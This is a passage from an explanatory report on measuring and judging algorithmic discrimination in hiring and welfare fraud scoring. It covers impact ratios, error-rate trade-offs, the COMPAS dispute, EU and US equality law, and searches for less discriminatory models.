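For the large employer, *r* is 26.4% and *z* is about 3.2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than twice in a thousand times. For the small employer, *z* is about 1.1, and chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in four. Statisticians conventionally call a result significant when *z* exceeds 1.96, which would happen by chance about one time in twenty.

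The small employer has not shown that its software is fair. The 95% confidence interval for its impact ratio runs from about 0.32 to 1.38, so the data are consistent with either severe discrimination against group B or a preference for it. The large employer's interval, from 0.56 to 0.88, includes 0.80. Its gap between the groups is almost certainly real, but the sample is too small to tell whether the underlying ratio would pass the four-fifths rule.

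With thousands of applicants, even minor differences in selection rates can be statistically significant. If 60,000 people apply from group A and 40,000 from group B, selection rates of 30% and 29% give a *z* of about 3.4, although the impact ratio is 0.97 and few people would think the gap important. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relies on the impact ratio for this reason.

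An analyst should therefore report the ratio to show the size of the gap, and a test or an interval to show how far to trust it. The 1978 guidelines allow for both. A ratio above 0.80 may still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a ratio below 0.80 may not count if it is based on small numbers and the difference is not statistically significant. Software that only reports "pass" at 0.80 ignores these exceptions. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticises computer scientists for treating the rule as if it were the legal concept, and recommends choosing statistical tests to suit the facts, such as the chi-squared test. For two groups, the chi-squared statistic is the square of *z*.

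The rule is also losing its official backing. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal law against discrimination at work, and its *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing requirements on adverse impact might apply to AI hiring tools. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, rely on an unconstitutional reading of that law. The EEOC then voted 2–1 on 8 December to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The impact ratio is still a useful statistic, and New York City has its own law that uses it.

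### Which outcome to count

The four-fifths rule was written for employment decisions, where being selected is good. When it is applied to a fraud score, where being selected is bad, the result can depend on whether the test compares the share of each group that is flagged or the share that is not.

Under its original plan, the housing office would have flagged 2,000 of 40,000 households. Suppose 800 of these were among the 10,000 households of foreign descent and 1,200 were among the other 30,000. The flagging rates are then 8% and 4%, so a household of foreign descent is twice as likely to face an investigation. But if the analyst measures the favourable outcome, not being flagged, the rates are 92% and 96%, and the impact ratio is 0.96, well above the pass mark.

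Both calculations are correct, but when an outcome is rare, the ratio between groups' rates of the common outcome will be close to 1 almost regardless of how unequally the rare outcome affects them. The ratio of flagging rates is much more informative for a benefits office, which should publish the four underlying counts so that others can calculate both ratios.

The result also depends on which stage the analyst measures. Under the 1978 guidelines, agencies look first at the whole hiring process, and if that shows no adverse impact, they will usually not act against one part of it. An employer could therefore use screening software with a ratio of 0.70 and make up the difference at interview. A rights check should measure the software separately because, although the final workforce may be balanced, the people in group B whom the software rejected never reached the interview.

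### Why small groups are hard to test

Some people face discrimination because of a combination of characteristics. Software might treat women and disabled people acceptably on average but still reject disabled women far too often. Analysts call groups defined by such combinations intersectional, and these groups quickly get smaller as characteristics are added. Of the 400 applicants in group B, perhaps 200 are women, 20 of those women are disabled, and 8 of those 20 are over 50.

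If the software selects 30% of all applicants, it could reject all eight of these women without producing a significant result. The chance that all eight would be rejected by luck is 0.7⁸, or 5.8%, which is just above the usual 5% threshold. With a selection rate of 5%, a group would need at least 59 members before rejecting all of them became significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the smallest share of rejections that could count as evidence of disadvantage for a group of a given size. An auditor who works out this limit beforehand can say which groups are large enough for the test to detect disadvantage. A report that lists "no significant disparity" for a group of eight misleads its readers, because the test could not have found one.

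Analysts can also mistake chance differences for discrimination. If they test many groups at the 5% level, about one test in twenty will give a false alarm even if the system is perfectly fair. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate when they make decisions, compared groups in 34 combinations of model and task. One impact ratio, at 0.774, fell below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. In that case, Anthropic's Sonnet model, acting as a recruiter, selected 64.6% of candidates with names typical of Black women and 50% of those with names typical of white men. A separate test of this case remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. But the study used only 24 invented profiles, and *AgentFairBench* treats the ratio as a screening statistic, partly because the four-fifths rule ignores sampling error and so is easily triggered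 in small samples.

The best remedy for small numbers is more data. The 1978 guidelines allow evidence from a longer period, or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. A provider whose software serves 200 employers could pool their results and test groups that are too small to test at any single employer. The provider would have to check that the employers use the software in the same way, since one firm's harsh cut-off could go unnoticed in the pooled average.

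### Errors, precision and calibration

To learn whether the system makes mistakes more often for some groups than for others, the housing office has to compare the system's scores with what investigators found, because unequal selection rates alone do not show this.

Under the office's revised plan, the score only ranks the files selected by the income match. The office tests this on 1,200 files that the income match would have picked and that investigators had already closed. It calls a file "flagged" if the score would have put it at the front of the queue.

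| | Households of foreign descent | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| All files | 300 | 900 |
| Flagged, fraud recorded | 105 | 189 |
| Flagged, no fraud | 70 | 126 |
| Not flagged, fraud recorded | 45 | 81 |
| Not flagged, no fraud | 80 | 504 |

Every common measure is a fraction made from these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Foreign descent | Others | Question about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
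| Selection rate | flagged ÷ all files | 58% | 35% | Does the score pick out both groups equally often? |
| False positive rate | honest and flagged ÷ all honest | 47% | 20% | Do honest households run the same risk of a wrongful flag? |
| False negative rate | fraudulent and missed ÷ all fraudulent | 30% | 30% | Are fraudulent households equally likely to escape? |
| Precision | fraudulent and flagged ÷ all flagged | 60% | 60% | Is a flag equally good evidence in both groups? |

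The score has the same precision and false negative rate for each group, but honest households of foreign descent are more than twice as likely as other honest households to be put at the front of the queue.

Calibration is similar to precision but applies to every value of the score. A score is calibrated across groups if, for each value *s*,

*P(fraud | score = s, group 1) = P(fraud | score = s, group 2)*

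If a score is calibrated and half of the households of foreign descent that score 7 have committed fraud, so have half of the other households that score 7. An investigator can then read a 7 the same way for every tenant. Precision is calculated over everyone above the cut-off, so it can still differ between groups if one has more members just above the cut-off and the other has more with the highest scores.

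These measures also go by other names, which can cause confusion. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses the "equal opportunity difference", which is one group's true positive rate minus another's. In hiring, that compares the shares of suitable applicants whom the software selects. The favourable outcome for a tenant is not being flagged, so the equivalent figures are the shares of honest households not flagged, which are 53% and 80%, a difference of 27 percentage points. If the analyst enters a flag as the "positive" outcome by mistake, the software will compare the shares of fraud caught, which are 70% in both groups, and report a difference of zero.

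### Why the measures conflict

The provider usually cannot equalise all four measures, because the groups have different base rates. A base rate is the share of a group that has the property the system is meant to predict. Here, investigators recorded fraud in 50% of the files on households of foreign descent and 30% of the other files.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out the equation behind the conflict. Call the base rate *p*, the precision *PPV* (for positive predictive value), and the false positive and false negative rates *FPR* and *FNR*. In a group of *N* people, *pN* are fraudulent, and the system catches *pN(1 − FNR)* of them. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so for every correct flag there are *(1 − PPV)/PPV* wrong ones. The number of honest people flagged is therefore

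*pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV*

Dividing by the number of honest people, *(1 − p)N*, gives the false positive rate:

*FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*

With a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3, the last two terms are the same for both groups. Only the first term differs:

*For p = 0.3: 0.3/0.7 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7 = 20%*

*For p = 0.5: 0.5/0.5 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.7 = 47%*

If base rates differ between groups and a system makes mistakes, then equal precision and equal false negative rates mean that the false positive rates must differ. This follows from arithmetic, so a better algorithm cannot avoid it. The office could equalise false positive rates by using a higher cut-off for households of foreign descent. It would then miss more fraud among them, and a flag would usually become stronger evidence of fraud for them than for other households. It would also be treating people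 differently because of their ethnic origin, which creates a separate legal problem.

Chouldechova notes that other researchers reached related results at the same time. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that when base rates differ between two groups, calibration conflicts with giving both groups the same average score among honest people and the same average score among fraudulent people.

The equation still allows the office to narrow the gap in false positive rates by improving precision. A provider overlooks this option if it answers every complaint by citing the impossibility result. If better information raised precision to 0.9 in both groups, with the same false negative rate, the false positive rates would fall to about 8% and 3%. The ratio between them would not change, but the gap would shrink from 27 percentage points to about 4.

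### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became famous through COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The tool, developed by Northpointe, rates defendants from 1 to 10. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis comparing the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the following two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) counted scores above 4 as predictions of reoffending.

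| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants | Who relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | ProPublica |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | ProPublica |
| Precision | 63% | 59% | Northpointe |

ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS risk-scoring tool was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. White defendants who did reoffend were more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to have received a low score. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups, and a separate critique by Flores and colleagues found that COMPAS was also well calibrated. ProPublica answered that this was the point of view of the judges who used the scores, and that things looked very different to people wrongly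 labelled as future criminals.

A single equation links both sides' figures. Chouldechova found that 51% of the Black defendants in the data and 39% of the white defendants had reoffended. With those base rates and the figures in the table, the equation gives false positive rates of 44% and 23%, almost exactly what ProPublica reported. If precision had been 60% and the false negative rate 40% for both groups, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% and 26%. So most of the gap follows from the difference in base rates once precision is roughly equal.

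Some critics said ProPublica had set the cut-off for high risk too low. Chouldechova checked the higher cut-off of 7 that they preferred and still found a significant imbalance. A more damaging criticism came in 2019, when *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* found that ProPublica had made a mistake in building its dataset and included too many reoffenders. Correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction changes the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main comparison still holds.

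The equation explains the gap but does not show that it is acceptable. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which high-risk defendants receive the longest penalty and low-risk defendants the shortest. The average gap in penalty between two groups is then the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in the share of each group rated high-risk. If a high-risk score adds 12 months in custody, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants serve about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants. If courts used the same score to offer drug treatment, a high score might be a benefit, and false negatives would be the bigger worry.

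The housing office should choose its measure based on what it does to the households it flags. If it stops their payments, the false positive rate deserves the most weight, because its mistakes harm honest households. The best objection is that this rate depends on the make-up of each group, so it can differ between groups even if the score treats two equally suspicious households in exactly the same way. A gap therefore shouldn't be treated as proof of a biased algorithm, but honest families still lose their rent money. Continuing to pay households during investigations, as the revised plan does, reduces the harm from every false positive whether or not the algorithm is biased.

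### What the figures cannot show

All these calculations assume that the office knows who committed fraud, but it has only its investigators' findings. Suppose investigators recorded honest reporting mistakes as fraud in the three neighbourhoods they visited most, but let people correct such mistakes elsewhere. Suppose also that 60 of the 150 recorded frauds among households of foreign descent were really mistakes, and that the score flagged 42 of those 60.

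The true base rate is then 30%, the same as for other households. Precision for households of foreign descent is 63 out of 175, or 36%, when the office thought it was 60%. Their false positive rate rises from 47% to 53%. The equal precision that made the score seem fair existed only because the records contained the same bias as the score. The original table could not have revealed this, so someone has to reread a sample of files from each neighbourhood without seeing the score or the original finding.

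Hiring has the same problem when software learns from managers' ratings. The guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000) say that possible bias in measures of job performance is a particular concern when groups differ significantly on those measures. They also advise employers not to let selection scores influence the performance ratings later used to test those scores. The housing office needs the same precaution, because an investigator who sees a high score may search harder and find more, which makes the score look accurate.

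Selection rates also leave out people who never applied. If an employer's advertisements put off most women, and only 50 exceptionally qualified women apply, the software may select them at the same rate as men, giving an impact ratio of 1.0. The 1978 guidelines therefore allow smaller differences to count as adverse impact where an employer has disproportionately discouraged a group from applying. Special recruitment can distort the figures in the other direction by bringing in an unusual mix of candidates. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* gives the example of firefighters hired from all over New York City to serve Brooklyn. An analyst has to decide whether to compare the women among them with the women of Brooklyn or of the whole city. In welfare, the missing people may be families who are entitled to benefits but are too afraid of an investigation to claim them.

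Finally, organisations often learn outcomes only for the people they select. An employer never finds out how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Under the housing office's original plan, investigators would have opened 2,000 files and learned nothing about the other 38,000 households. The office could have calculated precision, since it would know how many flagged households had committed fraud, but neither error rate, because it would not know how many of the households it had not investigated were honest or fraudulent.

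The usual answer is to investigate a random sample of unflagged cases, but this is inefficient when fraud is rare. If 1% of unflagged households had committed fraud, a random sample of 400 would turn up about four cases, too few to compare ethnic groups, and the office would have investigated about 396 honest households. The revised plan partly avoids this problem because investigators open every file the income match picks, whatever its score. The office will see outcomes for both low and high scores, though only among households with an income mismatch. It would lose some of those outcomes if a staff shortage left files at the back of the queue unopened.

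### Getting the sensitive data

A benefits office cannot compare ethnic groups unless it knows who belongs to them. The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, and the office usually has both on file, so it has little excuse for not testing whether the system treats people differently by sex or age.

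Article 4a of the AI Act permits the use of special categories of personal data to test for bias in two situations. The European Parliament and Council extended this permission to deployers in July 2026. First, providers of high-risk systems may process such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The Act will require them to do this from December 2027, and the permission already applies so that they can prepare. Second, deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, may use the data where strictly necessary to deal with bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The lawmakers mention in particular systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, such as a fraud-scoring system that learns from the investigations it triggered.

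Everyone who relies on the article has to meet six conditions:

| Condition | What it would mean for the housing office |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively | It must first consider testing without tenants' real ethnic origin |
| Technical limits on reuse, with strong security and pseudonymisation | Analysts work with codes in place of names, and investigators cannot search the data |
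| Strict, documented access controls | Only named staff with a duty of confidentiality may open the file |
| No transfer to other parties and no access by them | It may not send the file to the score's provider |
| Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | It keeps the totals and deletes the individual records |
| Written reasons why the processing was necessary and other data would not suffice | It records them before the test starts |

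The first condition should not be hard to satisfy. Synthetic data generated from records that lack ethnic origin cannot show how a score treats real ethnic groups. A recruiter could test the software without sensitive data by submitting invented CVs that differ only in the name, as in *AgentFairBench*, but this would show only whether names affect the results. Real applicants from different groups may also differ in their postcodes, career breaks and schools, and the software may use any of these as a proxy.

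The ban on transfers will probably cause more trouble. The provider understands the score and the office knows the tenants, but they cannot pool the sensitive records. An outside auditor faces the same obstacle. The auditor could write the test, have authorised staff at the office run it, and receive only the totals. That protects tenants' privacy, but the auditor has to trust the office to use the right file.

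Deleting the data creates another problem, because a score that passes this year may fail after its next update, and the office would then have to collect the data again to test it. If the office keeps the counts for each group, it can at least compare the new results with the old.

The European Parliament and Council justify the wider permission on the grounds that deployers can also cause bias, and that biased scoring could exclude some groups from public services. But the permission doesn't require anyone to test, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also stresses. Some managers will have a reason not to, because a test could produce evidence for a lawsuit.

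The American guidelines of 1978 address this incentive. Under them, employers are expected to keep records of how their selection procedures affect people of each race, sex and ethnic group. If an employer has no such data and employs fewer people from a group than the labour market would suggest, agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records. A deployer faces no such risk under Article 4a for lacking data.

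American policy is now moving away from collecting such data. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which larger employers break down their workforce by race, ethnicity and sex, and on 8 December it voted 2–1 to abolish the main one. According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), the agency's chair, Andrea Lucas, said that companies had used the figures to favour some groups in hiring, and that investigators could still demand data in individual cases. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against, said that discrimination would become harder to prove. The reports cover employees, not applicants, so nobody could calculate a selection rate from them. They mainly helped investigators decide which employers to investigate, and a power to demand data from one company is a poor substitute for that.

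### Estimating who belongs to which group

Even when the housing office is allowed to use sensitive data, it may not have the data. It could ask tenants their ethnic origin, but those who distrust the office may refuse to answer, and they may be the people the score disadvantages most. Analysts therefore often estimate group membership from names and addresses.

A common method of estimating which group a person belongs to starts with the share of people with their surname who belong to each group, then adjusts it for where the person lives. Suppose half the people with a surname belong to a minority, and members of the minority are three times as likely as others to live in a given postcode. The odds that someone with that surname and postcode belongs to the minority are then three to one, a probability of 75%. The calculation assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to where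 people live, which will not always be true.

Even random errors in assigning people to groups can hide a disparity. In the earlier example, the employer selected 30% of group A and 21% of group B. If the method puts 20% of each group in the wrong one, the analyst's "group A" contains 480 members of A and 80 of B, and its selection rate is 28.7%. The analyst's "group B" contains 320 members of B and 120 of A, and its rate is 23.5%. The impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.82 and *z* falls from 3.2 to about 1.9, so the software now passes both the four-fifths rule and the usual significance test, although it has not changed.

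Mistakes that are not random can make the measured gap too large or too small. If recruiters react to foreign-sounding names, a method based on names will miss people of foreign descent who escape this treatment because their names sound local, and so overstate the gap for the group as a whole. Addresses can cause a similar problem for the housing office. If the score penalises residents of three neighbourhoods and the method assumes that most of them are of foreign descent, it will count the other residents' high scores as evidence of ethnic disparity.

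The office cannot avoid Article 4a by estimating ethnic origin, because an estimate about a named tenant is probably sensitive data too. It would do better to combine estimates with volunteered data. If a few hundred tenants volunteered their ethnic origin, the office could compare their answers with the estimates and measure how often the method is wrong for each group. In the employer's case, an analyst who knew about the 20% error could use the estimated rates of 28.7% and 23.5% to calculate the true rates of 30% and 21%. The corrected figures would have a wider margin of error than figures from accurate records, and the volunteers might not be typical, so the office should publish the uncorrected figures as well.

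## When a disparity counts as unlawful discrimination

A disparity between groups can be large, well measured and still lawful. Suppose in the earlier hiring example that group A is men and group B is women, so the software selects 180 of 600 men (30%) and 84 of 400 women (21%). The software deducts points for any career break longer than six months, a rule it learned from the employer's past decisions. Sixty of the men and 160 of the women have had such a break, often because they stayed at home with young children. Whether the employer has broken the law depends on why it wants the deduction, how well the deduction works and what it could have used instead. European and American courts both consider these questions but differ on which side has to prove what.

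### The European test

*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) lists four main EU equality directives. One covers racial and ethnic origin, two cover sex, and one covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. The race directive extends to housing and social benefits, but the directive on disability and age applies only to work and training. A disabled tenant complaining about a fraud score would usually have to rely on national law.

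The definition of indirect discrimination is almost the same in all four, and a court can apply it to the career-gap rule in order:

- **A protected group.** Sex is a protected characteristic and being a parent is not, so a rejected mother would base her claim on the effect on women.
- **A particular disadvantage.** She has to show that the rule itself harms women. If the software selects 162 men (27%) and 102 women (25.5%) when someone reruns it without the deduction, the deduction costs women 18 places. EU law sets no fixed threshold like four-fifths. Once she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to justify the rule.
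- **A legitimate aim.** The employer might say that it wants people whose skills are up to date, which a court would probably accept.
- **Appropriate means.** The deduction has to serve that aim. The employer needs evidence that people with gaps really do have weaker skills in this job, which is more plausible for a tax adviser than for a warehouse worker.
- **Necessary means.** If a half-hour skills test would work as well and exclude fewer women, the employer should use the test. Even without such an alternative, the harm to women must not be out of proportion to what the employer gains.

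*Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) describes the ban on indirect discrimination as closer to a standard than a rule, and often difficult to apply. An employer therefore cannot rely on software to decide whether a disparity is unlawful, but it can collect the evidence a judge would want.

The European Convention on Human Rights has a similar test but a different scope. Article 14 prohibits discrimination only in the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights, and claimants bring their cases against states, so the Convention matters more to the housing office than to a private employer. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether a difference in treatment has an objective and reasonable justification, which requires a legitimate aim and methods reasonably proportionate to it. In a 2007 case about Roma children whom Czech authorities had placed in special schools, the court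 accepted that statistics can create a presumption of indirect discrimination without proof of intent. The court generally gives governments more latitude over economic and social policy but requires very strong reasons for treating people differently because of sex or ethnic origin.

### The American test

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US law on discrimination at work. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to a power company that required a high school diploma and a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court held that such requirements could be unlawful even without discriminatory intent, and Congress added this rule, known as disparate impact, to the statute in 1991.

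| | EU equality law | Title VII |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantage | The applicant raises a presumption that the rule disadvantages women | The applicant proves that a particular practice causes the disparity |
| Justification | The employer shows a legitimate aim and appropriate, necessary means | The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity |
| Alternatives | Part of necessity, so mainly the employer's problem | The applicant shows an equally effective alternative that the employer refuses to adopt |
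| Final weighing | A court may find the harm out of proportion to the benefit | No separate step |

In either system, the employer would want to compare results with and without the deduction, study whether career gaps predict poor performance, and record the alternatives it tried. Americans call this kind of study a validation study, and it can be demanding. For one common type, which tests whether a selection procedure predicts performance, the Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements in the 1978 guidelines.

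The European and American tests could give different results if removing the deduction made the software slightly less accurate. Suppose the software correctly predicts the performance of 71% of recruits with the deduction and 70.5% without it. A European employer would have to persuade the court that the extra half a percentage point justified 18 women losing places. An American applicant would have to show that the version without the deduction was as effective, and the half-point difference might defeat her claim.

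American law has not settled how much a less discriminatory alternative may cost. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, read the cases as allowing some additional cost. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's much stricter reading, an employer would almost certainly win, because it need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful, and a claimant loses if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable.

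The law is also less clear than the table suggests about who must look for alternatives. Soon after *Griggs*, some federal courts required employers to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975 the Supreme Court described a third step in which the claimant could point to one. The Court made that step harder for claimants on 5 June 1989. Congress responded in 1991 by restoring the law on alternatives "as it existed on June 4, 1989", but did not say what that law was. Black and colleagues argue that, because of this uncertainty, courts may still consider alternatives when deciding whether the employer has justified its practice.

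### Proxies and direct discrimination

EU law generally allows no justification for direct discrimination. If the career-gap rule counts as direct discrimination, the employer's study of performance will not justify it.

An AI system can directly discriminate by sex even if sex has been deleted from its data. According to *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024), British and EU courts treat the use of a criterion as direct discrimination if it corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic. In a British case from 1990, a council let people of state pension age swim free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so a 61-year-old man had to pay while his wife did not. The House of Lords found direct sex discrimination, which did not require the council to have intended any harm to men. US law differs because disparate treatment, the nearest American equivalent,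 requires intent.

The same reasoning would probably apply to software that deducted points for maternity leave. But a court would normally treat a general career-gap rule as indirect discrimination, since 60 of the 220 people it affects are men.

Machine learning makes this line harder to draw. Career gaps, part-time work, choice of degree and hobbies don't individually identify women, but a model might combine them into a pattern that does so almost perfectly. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposes asking whether the model's inputs can stand in for the protected characteristic and whether the model actually uses them that way. If both are true, the paper argues, there is a case for direct discrimination. This sensibly extends the swimming-pool case, but a rejected applicant could hardly prove both points without access to the model.

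American scholars disagree about whether proxy discrimination is a kind of disparate impact or a separate wrong. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) reports the worry that disparate impact law cannot prevent it, because a proxy that predicts well will count as a business necessity. Some writers conclude that the law needs reform. Others, including Alexander and Cole, consider unintentional proxy discrimination less harmful because it is often rational and too hidden to reinforce contempt for a group, though the applicants it excludes still lose the job.

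Indirect discrimination seems the better category for most proxies that a model learns. Almost every useful variable correlates with some protected characteristic, and treating the use of all such variables as direct discrimination would forbid it however good the reason. Direct discrimination should cover exact proxies and models that in effect reconstruct the characteristic. For other proxies, the worry about the business necessity defence is justified unless someone seriously looks for a less discriminatory alternative.

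### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

More than one model can be the most accurate, and these models can produce different disparities. Employers often overlook this and assume that reducing a disparity must reduce accuracy. For example, five men and five women apply for a job, and three people in each group are suitable. Two models each judge eight of the ten applicants correctly. The first rejects two suitable women, so it selects three men and one woman. The second rejects one suitable man and one suitable woman, so it selects two men and two women.

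Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. Black, Koepke and colleagues infer from it that an equally accurate and less discriminatory model almost always exists. They argue that companies should therefore have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for one before deploying a model with disparate effects. The company has the data and already compares many versions of a model for accuracy, whereas a rejected applicant has neither the data nor the money for such a search. The researchers concede that the reduction in disparity may be small, especially if the original model makes few errors. Their main practical example is the lender Upstart, where an independent monitor found models with less disparity and comparable performance even though it did not explore every stage of development.

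Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, tested how much simple retraining can reduce disparity. They drew 45 samples from each of three public datasets on income, employment and mortgages. On every sample, they trained 5,000 models of each of three types, each model on a different random part of the data. Disparity often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, the expected improvement from training another was only hundredths of a percent.

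A company can use this pattern to decide when to stop. If training one more model costs *c*, and reducing the disparity by one unit is worth *b*, it can stop when

*b × expected further reduction ≤ c*

The company does not know the expected reduction, so Hays and colleagues calculate an upper limit on it by multiplying the highest plausible chance that the next model will beat the best so far by the largest improvement still possible. The company can show a court the result as evidence that it searched long enough, although the court might set a different value for *b*. Training each model in the experiment cost about $0.00004, so cost would have been a weak reason not to search. Commercial lenders train on far more data, which makes each attempt more expensive and probably makes the models more alike.

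An improvement in testing may also be partly luck. If the employer picks the model with the smallest measured gap out of 100, it will tend to pick one whose gap happened to look small in that sample. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, therefore chose the best model on one set of data and measured it again on another. On a large income dataset, the reduction persisted for every type of model. Compared with the average candidate model, the selected decision tree narrowed the gap in selection rates by 4.5 percentage points. The selected random forest, which combines many trees, narrowed it by up to about one point and was slightly more useful. Logistic regression narrowed it by 1.7 points but was somewhat less useful. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was small to begin with, none of the reductions was statistically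 significant.

These tests used unseen records from the same source, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the applicants change. A company cannot know this beforehand, but it can measure selection rates again after deployment.

Laufer and colleagues also warn against judging alternatives in court by past data alone. A claimant could always build a model that fits old cases perfectly but would be useless for new ones, so courts need to ask whether an alternative is reasonable. Courts should be just as careful when judging a company's discarded models. In one of the random forest searches, the chosen model turned out to be the least discriminatory candidate only 37% of the time, so a company searching in good faith will often reject a less discriminatory model.

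*Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a method by Gillis and colleagues that, for simple linear models, either finds a less discriminatory model within the business's stated limits or shows that none exists. For more flexible models, Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the best alternative can be computationally intractable, though a company with full information about the population could efficiently find one that comes close.

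Nobody has counted how often companies find such alternatives. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors in American lending, where such searches are common. Lenders usually searched by removing one variable at a time and retraining the model, although several participants thought this no longer worked for complex models. A few lenders compared thousands of candidates and accepted a 1–2% loss of performance. Others accepted no loss, which makes it much easier to report that no alternative exists. One participant pointed out that lenders let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or even 5% before retraining it, and asked why a similar loss was unacceptable when it would reduce discrimination.

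### Correcting a model by group

Since 1991, Title VII has explicitly forbidden employers from setting a lower cut-off for women on employment tests to close the gap, or from adjusting scores by race or sex. EU law allows some positive action, but the Court of Justice has rejected automatic preference for equally qualified women where the employer does not consider each candidate individually. The permission in Article 4a of the AI Act to use sensitive data does not exempt anyone from equality law.

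A less direct correction is to keep sex out of the model, train several versions, and use data on sex only to choose among them. Many American lenders are nervous even about this. According to the 2026 interviews, they often bar model developers from seeing data on race or the results of bias tests. One engineer said colleagues were told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its developers an automatic bias estimate but limited how often they could use it, because it feared that repeated runs would amount to using demographic data indirectly.

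Their fear has a basis in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better, and the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against those who would have been promoted. The Office of Legal Counsel reads the case broadly, arguing that an employer who chooses a neutral rule in order to change the racial balance intentionally discriminates against the people who lose by the change. If the same argument applies to sex, the employer would be discriminating against the 18 men who would lose their places if it dropped the career-gap deduction. They did nothing wrong, and the employer would be choosing a different model partly because of their sex.

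The best reply is that nobody is entitled to a particular model. The employer must choose one of many, and any of them will apply the same rule to every applicant. In *Ricci*, the candidates had already studied for and taken the exam, but the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. The reply seems convincing when the models are about equally accurate and the employer chooses before anyone applies. It becomes less convincing as the employer gives up more accuracy, because better candidates start losing places to weaker ones. It does not justify separate cut-offs for different groups.

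The Supreme Court may soon limit the use of this reply. Balingit (2026) reports in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* that the Court has agreed to hear a challenge to the admissions policy of four selective schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. Parents say the policy, though neutral on its face, was designed to admit more Black and Latino children at the expense of Asian Americans. The original court dismissed the case because Asian American students were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. The justices will decide whether a group that says a neutral policy targeted it must also show disproportionate harm. If they decide that it doesn't have to, men might be able to challenge an employer's choice of model even though the model still selected them more often than women.

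### The US federal withdrawal

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. *Executive Order 14281*, a summary by the law firm Taft, quotes the order's aim of ending disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order required the attorney general and the head of the EEOC to review pending investigations and lawsuits within 45 days, HR Dive reported.

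The Justice Department then removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which bans discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program notes that it did not ask for public comment first. The Departments of the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor issued similar rules between May and July 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its rule on credit discrimination. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate impact cases in August, arguing that they exceeded its authority and in effect required companies to make decisions based on race. The EEOC's December vote against the four-fifths rule was part of the same campaign.

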